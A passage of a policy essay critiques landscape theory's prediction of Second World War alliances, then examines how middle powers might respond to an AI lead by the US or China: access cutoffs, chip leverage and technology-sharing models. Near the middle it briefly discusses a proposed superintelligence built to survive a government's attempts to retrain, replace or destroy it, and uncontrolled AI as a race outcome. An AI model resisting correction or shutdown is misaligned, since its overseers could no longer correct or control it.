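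The result also depends heavily on a few large countries. The scores in the original data file, the University of Michigan's *ASIM.1937.raw* (1996), imply that separating Germany from the Soviet Union contributes −39.6 of the −94.23, separating Germany from France −16.2, and separating Germany from Britain −12.6, together almost three-quarters of the total. France, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union had signed defence treaties in 1935 with Germany in mind, so a newspaper reader in 1936 could have guessed much of how the countries would divide.

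The harder question in 1936 was whether Britain and France would end up fighting Germany or joining it against the Soviet Union. The two stable divisions are only 3.2 points apart, and removing one entry from the data file reverses their order. That entry is a border dispute between France and Germany, worth 6.1 points. Without it, the real division would have an energy of −88.1, and the alliance of nearly all Europe against the Soviet Union would have a lower one, −91.06. Yet Hitler had said in 1935, after Germany recovered the Saar region, that he had no more claims on French territory. Someone scoring the pair in 1936 might reasonably have believed him or not. Axelrod and Bennett's file dates the scoring to July 1991, long after the outcome was known.

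### Two camps or three

The physicist Serge Galam made two criticisms. The first, in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* (1998), concerns frustration, the physics term for a situation in which no arrangement can satisfy every pair at once, as when three mutual enemies have to fit into two camps. Galam argued that the model Axelrod and Bennett had fitted to their data contained no frustration, although most of their conclusions relied on it. Axelrod and Bennett stood by their results in *Response to Galam's Comment* (1998).

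The data seem to support their view here. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all have negative propensities with one another, as the University of Michigan's *asim.1937.prop* (1992) shows in its scores for every pair a year later. As with A, B and C in the example, at least one pair of enemies has to share a camp.

Galam's second criticism is much more damaging. Bennett's program considered only two camps, as Bennett (1991) explains in *Alliance_Sim.doc*. Florian and Galam (2000), in *Optimizing Conflicts in the Formation of Strategic Alliances*, kept the same data and the same formula but allowed any number of camps from one to 17. They found a single stable division, with three alliances and an energy of −132.36, far below −94.23 and −91.06:

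- the Soviet Union and Greece
- Germany, Italy, Estonia and Latvia
- Britain, France, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Yugoslavia, Poland, Romania, Hungary, Portugal, Finland and Lithuania

This alignment differs greatly from the actual one. It has Hungary, Romania and Finland as allies of Britain, but all three fought the Soviet Union alongside Germany.

The three-camp result comes mainly from the Soviet Union's poor scores with the democracies. In the two-camp version, Britain and France share a camp with a state they dislike because the only alternative is to share one with Germany. When a third camp is allowed, separating the Soviet Union from Britain and France lowers the energy by another 25 points, about two-thirds of the whole improvement. The predicted wartime alliance between Churchill and Stalin therefore depends largely on the assumption that there would be two camps.

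Hatamian defends the assumption by arguing that fighting two enemies at once is harder than fighting one, and that a common enemy makes it easier to find allies. A war may therefore push states into two camps even if their likes and dislikes would produce three. This is a sensible account of June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Churchill offered Stalin help the same day. But the formula doesn't include the disadvantage of fighting a second enemy. To make two camps the best answer again, it would have to penalize each division into three by more than 38 points, about 40 percent of the energy of the real line-up. Nobody has worked out from the events of the 1930s whether the disadvantage was large enough to justify such a penalty.

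Unlike the two-camp answer, the three-camp answer also reflects Europe's three centres of power in the summer of 1939, before Stalin accepted Hitler's offer. Poland was on the British side by then, too.

### Adding neutral states

Florian and Galam also let states be neutral in the two-camp version, but no state became neutral, not even Portugal. Hatamian got a different result by changing the distances between camps. He kept the two warring camps at a distance of 1 from each other and put a neutral camp less than half that distance from both. A neutral state then has a little friction with friends in each warring camp instead of a lot with friends in one of them.

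With this change Portugal becomes neutral, and the other 16 states stay where they were. Hatamian then tried some states outside the original 17. On 1939 data, Sweden had a total score of 0.129 with the Allied camp and 0.675 with the Axis. Joining the Axis would give it friction of 0.129 with the Allies. Neutrality at distance d would give total friction of d × (0.129 + 0.675), so Sweden stays neutral if d is below 0.16 and joins Germany if d is above that. The model places Switzerland in the Allied camp.

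Of the five larger European states that stayed out of the war throughout, the original test included only Portugal. The rule about formal pacts excluded Sweden and Switzerland, and Axelrod and Bennett also excluded Spain because of its civil war. These omissions made a division into two camps look more natural than it was. Hatamian's version can describe Sweden's neutrality, but only with a value of d that nobody could have looked up in 1939.

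In another version, Hatamian kept two camps but let both liking and dislike between countries weaken with distance. If they halve over any distance between roughly 830 and 1,800 kilometres, only Portugal changes sides, joining the Allies. He takes the stability of the other 16 countries as evidence that the method is sound. That is reasonable within limits, but placing Portugal correctly is a weak test because its earlier place in the German camp depended on about a tenth of a point.

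### What one good fit is worth

The figure of one in 430 assumes that the 17 states chose sides independently, but they did not. Suppose they moved in four blocs: the western democracies, the Soviet Union, Germany with Italy, and the small states of eastern Europe. Four blocs can split into two camps in only eight ways, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. The true chance of a lucky guess lies somewhere between these figures, and the war provides only one case for testing the prediction.

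Axelrod and Bennett also had to choose the countries, the factors, the weights and the measure of size before they ran the test. Bennett's documentation lists six versions of the scoring program, some of them for later periods. In one version, the dislike between fascist and communist states was 50% stronger than the dislike either had for democracies, and in the next all three were equal. Such choices are legitimate, and equal weights are the least arbitrary. But people who know how a war ended can't easily ignore it when they decide which factors matter. Trade and existing alliances would have been just as reasonable to score as religion.

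Other cases give the theory little support. Axelrod and several colleagues applied it to nine computer companies that formed rival groups over the Unix operating system, and one of their two equally good answers placed every company correctly except IBM. When Florian and Galam removed the limit of two camps, they found 150 stable arrangements, averaging between six and seven camps. They also applied their own version to the break-up of Yugoslavia, and it produced 28 different maps depending on the weights. The real map came up in 12 percent of cases, while a federation of Serbia, Croatia, Bosnia, Montenegro and Vojvodina, which never existed, came up in 42 percent.

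A larger problem for forecasting a war is that the theory doesn't predict when countries will align or fight. Germany and the Soviet Union had by far the worst score of any pair. But for the 22 months of their pact, until Hitler attacked, a forecast based on the 1936 data would have looked badly wrong about the most important relationship in Europe.

The theory also leaves out the changing odds of victory. Who seemed to be winning had a great deal to do with why Italy joined the war in 1940 and Romania changed sides in 1944, but in the formula a state's propensities stay the same whether its camp is advancing or collapsing. The theory also can't represent France's surrender or the entry of the United States, which isn't on its list of states.

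A serious forecast of a new contest would need a list of every state that might take part, including those likely to stay out, and a score for each pair of states. People who did not know the outcome would have to choose the factors and weights, then test them unchanged on many past wars to see how often they worked. The forecaster would also need a rule for how many camps to expect, an estimate of how governments respond when one side pulls ahead, and a date by which the forecast could be proved wrong.

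Choosing a measure of size would be especially difficult in a contest over AI. Measured by computing power, countries other than the United States and China are so small that they would hardly affect the result. Measured by economic output, the United States is less than twice as large as China, and the other countries together are larger than both. A forecaster could therefore predict different camps from the same likes and dislikes, depending on the measure used.

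*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models meant to reproduce a real case from simpler ones meant to suggest how something might work. Landscape theory is more convincing as the second kind. Hatamian likewise thinks the theory's main value to military planners is showing a range of plausible line-ups, so that they don't prepare only for the most likely one. In 1936 it could have shown a British planner that an alliance with Stalin against Hitler and one with Hitler against Stalin were both worth planning for, but not which to expect.

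## What other states can do about one country's lead in AI

Japan, France and Canada have too little computing power to compete for the lead in AI, but the outcome will still affect them. Writers on AI policy call such countries middle powers, meaning states with substantial wealth or industry that don't build the most advanced systems. In 1940 a state in that position could join either side or try to stay out of the war, though a neighbour might invade it anyway. Some writers think middle powers have a similar choice over AI, while others think they have little choice.

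### A weapon or a product

Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in AI Frontiers (*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, 2025) that whether other countries can stay neutral depends on what the United States and China think they are competing for.

If the countries leading in AI treat it as a weapon, each will share its best systems only with a few trusted partners. A middle power would then have to pick a patron, make itself too useful to cut off, and show that it can keep secrets. Leicht compares this kind of sharing with Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries, and with the way NATO allies receive sensitive nuclear technology under tight safeguards.

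If the United States and China treat AI as a traded good, like oil, both will want customers. A middle power can then deal with both, and needs only something to sell so that it can pay for chips and models. Leicht's example is India, which has tried to stay on fairly good terms with China while tying its economy closely to the United States.

A middle power's choice is hardest if the United States restricts access to its best AI while China sells slightly older systems cheaply to everyone. A country that took the Chinese offer would do well until the restricted systems became essential to its industry or defence. By then it might have lost its chance to join the countries with access to them.

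Leicht expects more restrictions if AI proves more useful to armies than to businesses, if the best models stay far ahead of those anyone can download, and if American-controlled chips stay scarce. In July 2025 he thought both governments were undecided, but by May 2026, in *Cut Off*, he expected access to the best AI to become scarce and selective.

### Two weeks in June

Events soon supported his view. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company at first gave access to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organizations. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended access to Europe, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency (Andersson Lipcsey 2026).

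Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

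On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls four days later, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and Americans lost access too, so the order doesn't seem to have been meant to punish allies. But American organizations regained access first, and European governments had no say in these decisions. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the episode "a massive wake-up call" in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Cohere competes with Anthropic, so he had a commercial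 reason to say this, but his description seems fair.

A company could also cut off a country without an order from Washington. Segal warns that AI firms could do this to weaker states in a dispute over taxes or online content rules.

### Trading chips for access

Forethought published a plan in 2026 to prevent this. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that, by default, the US economy will then dwarf every other. But the United States might lose to China without help, so middle powers can ask for something in return for helping.

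Other states' most valuable asset is their place in the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply materials and memory. Under Forethought's plan, these countries would keep supplying the United States and support it diplomatically and militarily. In exchange, their companies would get American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to that of American forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting American data centres and buying shares in the leading AI companies.

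Access to AI models alone might be enough to keep a middle power rich. AI produces most of its value in combination with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, and most of those are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, a German manufacturer that uses their models could keep much of the gain. If one company had no serious competitor, it could set its prices high enough to take nearly all of the gain.

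The plan depends on middle powers having an alternative, so Forethought wants them to be willing to sell their chips and chip-making machines to China instead if the United States refuses access. It admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today. American export rules would also make it harder, because they already cover some machines that other countries make with American technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that Washington could respond by restricting advanced chips or using its military alliances as leverage, and advises against using the supply of chip-making equipment to apply pressure at all.

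A larger problem is that the United States can work on replacing its suppliers. Suppose it would lose 10 units a year without Dutch machines until it could make its own, and 4 a year by sharing its best AI. Over ten years, it would lose 40 by sharing. If a replacement is five years away, it would lose 50 without the machines, so it keeps sharing. Once a replacement is less than four years away, it does better by ending the deal, so the Dutch would lose their access while the United States still needed their machines. This is the commitment problem that Fearon used to explain wars, and it gives a supplier good reason to ask for benefits early, in a form that nobody can take back.

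Forethought proposes that allies demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks its commitments to them. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and has the same weakness, which is that the threat is hard to believe. The Dutch government, for example, seems unlikely to attack a data centre in the United States over a licensing dispute.

Forethought's plan has a second stage, in case middle powers fall far behind anyway. They would use their remaining leverage to get the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to help it attack or dominate them. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, but its government would have to give up control of its own military for good, as Forethought points out. To be a real guarantee, the system would have to survive a later president's attempts to retrain it, replace it or bomb the computers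 it runs on. A more modest agreement, that military AI obey international law and that allies can read the rules it follows, seems much more achievable, though a later government could reverse it.

### Betting on a patron

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It assumes that governments fail to agree on limits and that AI takes over most AI research. The country with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps growing. The race ends with one superpower dominating the world, with a losing superpower attacking before the leader becomes too strong to stop, or with AI that nobody controls.

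Middle powers can't do much about any of these. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI projects by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Britain and France could threaten nuclear war, but they would struggle to say exactly what would trigger it and could not carry out the threat gradually.

The remaining strategy is what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. The patron would have to build the decisive AI first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival, and then choose to respect its ally's independence. If each of these had an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the wager would have about a 41 percent chance of success. At 90 percent each, the chance would be about 66 percent.

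Allying with a stronger country may still be better than the alternatives, since a neutral country faces the same risks of war and loss of control without a patron's goodwill. The paper's conclusions also depend heavily on assuming that AI speeds up its own development without limit. If progress levels off, perhaps no country will become dominant, although the paper still expects middle powers to lose diplomatic influence as foreign companies automate their economies.

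### Sharing technology to prevent a race

A leading country may have its own reasons to share technology. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader gives technology to a rival so that the rival won't race, which economists would call deterring entry.

Their model has two states, one of them ahead. In each period, either state can fund research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner from then on and harms the loser. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

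The two states can make a deal in which the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the follower stays the same distance behind. If either breaks the deal, they return to racing permanently. As long as the deal holds, the leader is certain to finish first, the follower gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

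Whether they will accept depends on the size of the lead. In one example, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and one discovery in ten is transformative. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4:

| Leader is ahead by | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Willing to hold back | Willing to share | Deal |
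| 3 or more | Willing to hold back | Prefers not to share | Race |

A follower that is very close thinks it can win, while one that is far behind no longer worries the leader enough to be worth a deal, though it still does research because ordinary discoveries are valuable too. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect requires high stakes. If the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, the leader in this example would have less to fear from a race and would refuse to share at any distance.

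If ordinary discoveries have little value, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal, but if their value is very high, no deal can prevent a race. Greater expected harm from accidents can make a deal more likely, since a leader who fears a distant follower's accidents may share technology just to stop the follower's research.

For some parameter values in the model, the deal holds even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research, because that research would cost the follower money and risk an accident, while the deal gives it technology for free. The deal can also hold if the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, as long as the leader shares some technology on a fixed schedule.

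Sharing technology with a rival can prevent a race where paying it not to compete fails. A follower that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until it could no longer win a race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the money and races. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

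Middle powers have reason to worry about how they get their AI. A country that uses an American model over the internet learns little about how to build one, so if the United States cuts off access, the country will be little closer to having its own. A copy of the model, or engineers who have helped train one, would strengthen the country's position much more in a later negotiation.

Britain regained access to American nuclear weapon designs partly by building its own bombs. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended the wartime cooperation, but the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos kept what they had learned. By 1957 Britain had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share weapon designs again. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had also made the United States keener on capable allies.

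Stafford and Trager's example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several states that could have built a bomb within a decade refused to sign the first American and Soviet draft until it included a promise of help with civilian nuclear power. But critics of the nuclear analogy argue that American pressure did more to stop the spread of the bomb, and Stafford and Trager themselves cite evidence that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

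If the model is right, the United States has more reason to make this kind of deal with China, which is months behind, than with Canada, which isn't in the race. Middle powers could change that by building a serious AI project together, even one that never took the lead. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others proposed something similar, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). According to Reed's (2026) summary of an interview with Leicht, he sees promise in a joint project but expects it won't happen. One obstacle, according to Brookings, is that European governments are still competing over where to put the computers, whose company should lead and who should pay.

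### What governments and companies have done

So far most middle powers have stayed close to the United States. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Brookings counted 24 signatories by September 2026. The European Union joined in late June, while the United States was still restricting the EU's access to the best models.

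The Netherlands, which has perhaps the most leverage of any middle power, also joined that month. Its trade minister was in Washington to lobby against a bill that would limit ASML's business in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), and joining did not settle that dispute, the country's main complaint.

The United Arab Emirates bargained harder and got access to advanced models in return for offering money and energy for American data centres. Chatham House describes this as the position of "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

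China set up a rival group in July, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both this group and Pax Silica. In August, Reuters obtained a draft American letter telling partners that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and groups with conflicting expectations, according to NDTV's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Competition With China*. Reuters could not find out when the United States would send it. Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a joint project by middle powers that is unrelated to China.

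On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco, but the Netherlands did not. The preamble, as printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), recognizes the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but this wording is not a promise to supply any particular model.

France has tried to bring governments and companies together on AI safety. On 9 November, governments including France and Canada and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to develop common tests, publish results that aren't sensitive and warn one another about serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International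 security of the AI* (2026) notes. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Middle powers could learn more about the dangers of American models through the agreement, but it doesn't give them a right to use those models.

Companies' choices of AI models don't always follow these groups. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 models for anyone to download, according to ORF Middle East. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese models of this kind because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The Record's account of the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Firms in countries such as Japan and Germany have the same reasons to use these models.

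China's downloadable AI models give middle powers a real alternative, because China can't recall copies that other countries already have. But it can stop releasing new models, and NDTV reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its best ones. A country that relied on old copies would fall a little further behind each month.

### How this differs from entering the war

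Leicht draws comparisons with alliances of the Cold War and after, and nobody seems to have compared the position of middle powers in detail with the choices states made from 1939 to 1945. The two situations probably differ most in what happens to a state that waits.

Turkey joined the Second World War near its end, and the Soviet Union joined the war against Japan similarly late, yet both got what they wanted. A country that joins the AI leader late may have nothing left to offer. If the leader's AI is designing its chips and running its factories, the leader needs less from other countries every year.

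Countries that waited to choose a side could see who would win. Suppose a middle power that chooses today would gain 10 if it backs the winner and lose 4 if it backs the loser, and each side is equally likely to win. Choosing now is worth 3 on average. Waiting two years until the winner is clear is better only if the winner would still give more than 3 for its help. The Allies were still rewarding countries for their help in 1945, so waiting was often sensible. If an AI lead compounds, the reward for helping late could fall to nothing, and middle powers would have to choose while they could still back the losing side, as Mussolini did.

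A small state can also have more influence over the outcome in AI than it had in the Second World War. Bulgaria could hardly change who won the war, but the Netherlands, with fewer than 20 million people, could slow either superpower for years by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines. Its influence is more like that of the United States in 1940, though it is more exposed to retaliation because it has no ocean to protect it.

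Help with AI is easier to withdraw than most wartime aid. Truman ended Lend-Lease in August 1945, days after Japan agreed to surrender, but Britain could still use the tanks and ships it had received. An AI service stops working as soon as the provider cuts off access. A closer parallel is the American oil that Japan lost in 1941, although Japan had fuel in storage and a country can't store a service that runs on someone else's computers.

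During the Second World War, a British firm could not legally trade with Germany, so Britain's choice of side also bound its firms. Today a government can sign an American declaration while its banks run Chinese models. This makes it easier for a country to avoid taking sides, at least until governments forbid companies to use those models. The House chairmen have already recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work.

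Whether the leading country keeps needing allies depends partly on its rival. The United States kept helping Western Europe after 1945 because it wanted support against the Soviet Union. Middle powers can bargain with Washington today because China is close behind, and they would lose most of that leverage if China dropped out of the race. They therefore gain influence from a close race, though the models of racing suggest that close races are often more dangerous. A Japanese government that cared about both influence and safety would have to decide how much danger to accept to keep its influence.

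### What would settle it

If a supplier of chip-making equipment, such as the Netherlands or Japan, got binding terms for access to frontier AI, that would be the clearest sign that middle powers have a real choice. The agreement would have to specify the level of access, require notice before any cut-off, and automatically penalize the United States for breaking the terms. One possible penalty would be to suspend the regular servicing that chipmakers need for their ASML machines.

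The next emergency would test such an agreement. If Washington again stopped foreigners from using a model but Dutch agencies kept their access, Forethought's strategy would look much stronger. If the agencies lost access too, the agreement would have achieved little, and the case for keeping copies of models at home would be very strong.

How long the United States needs to replace its foreign suppliers matters just as much. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects this to take a handful of years. In an interview on the podcast High Variance, Leicht discussed a similarly short window for middle powers to act. If American companies are still buying ASML's best machines in the mid-2030s, foreign suppliers' leverage will have lasted longer than either suggested.

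A country's ability to stay neutral between the United States and China depends on the models that anyone can download. While these stay within months of the best American models, a country can refuse both patrons and lose fairly little. If the gap grows to years, or China stops releasing such models, a country that refuses will lose much more, and more countries will have to accept whatever terms a patron offers.
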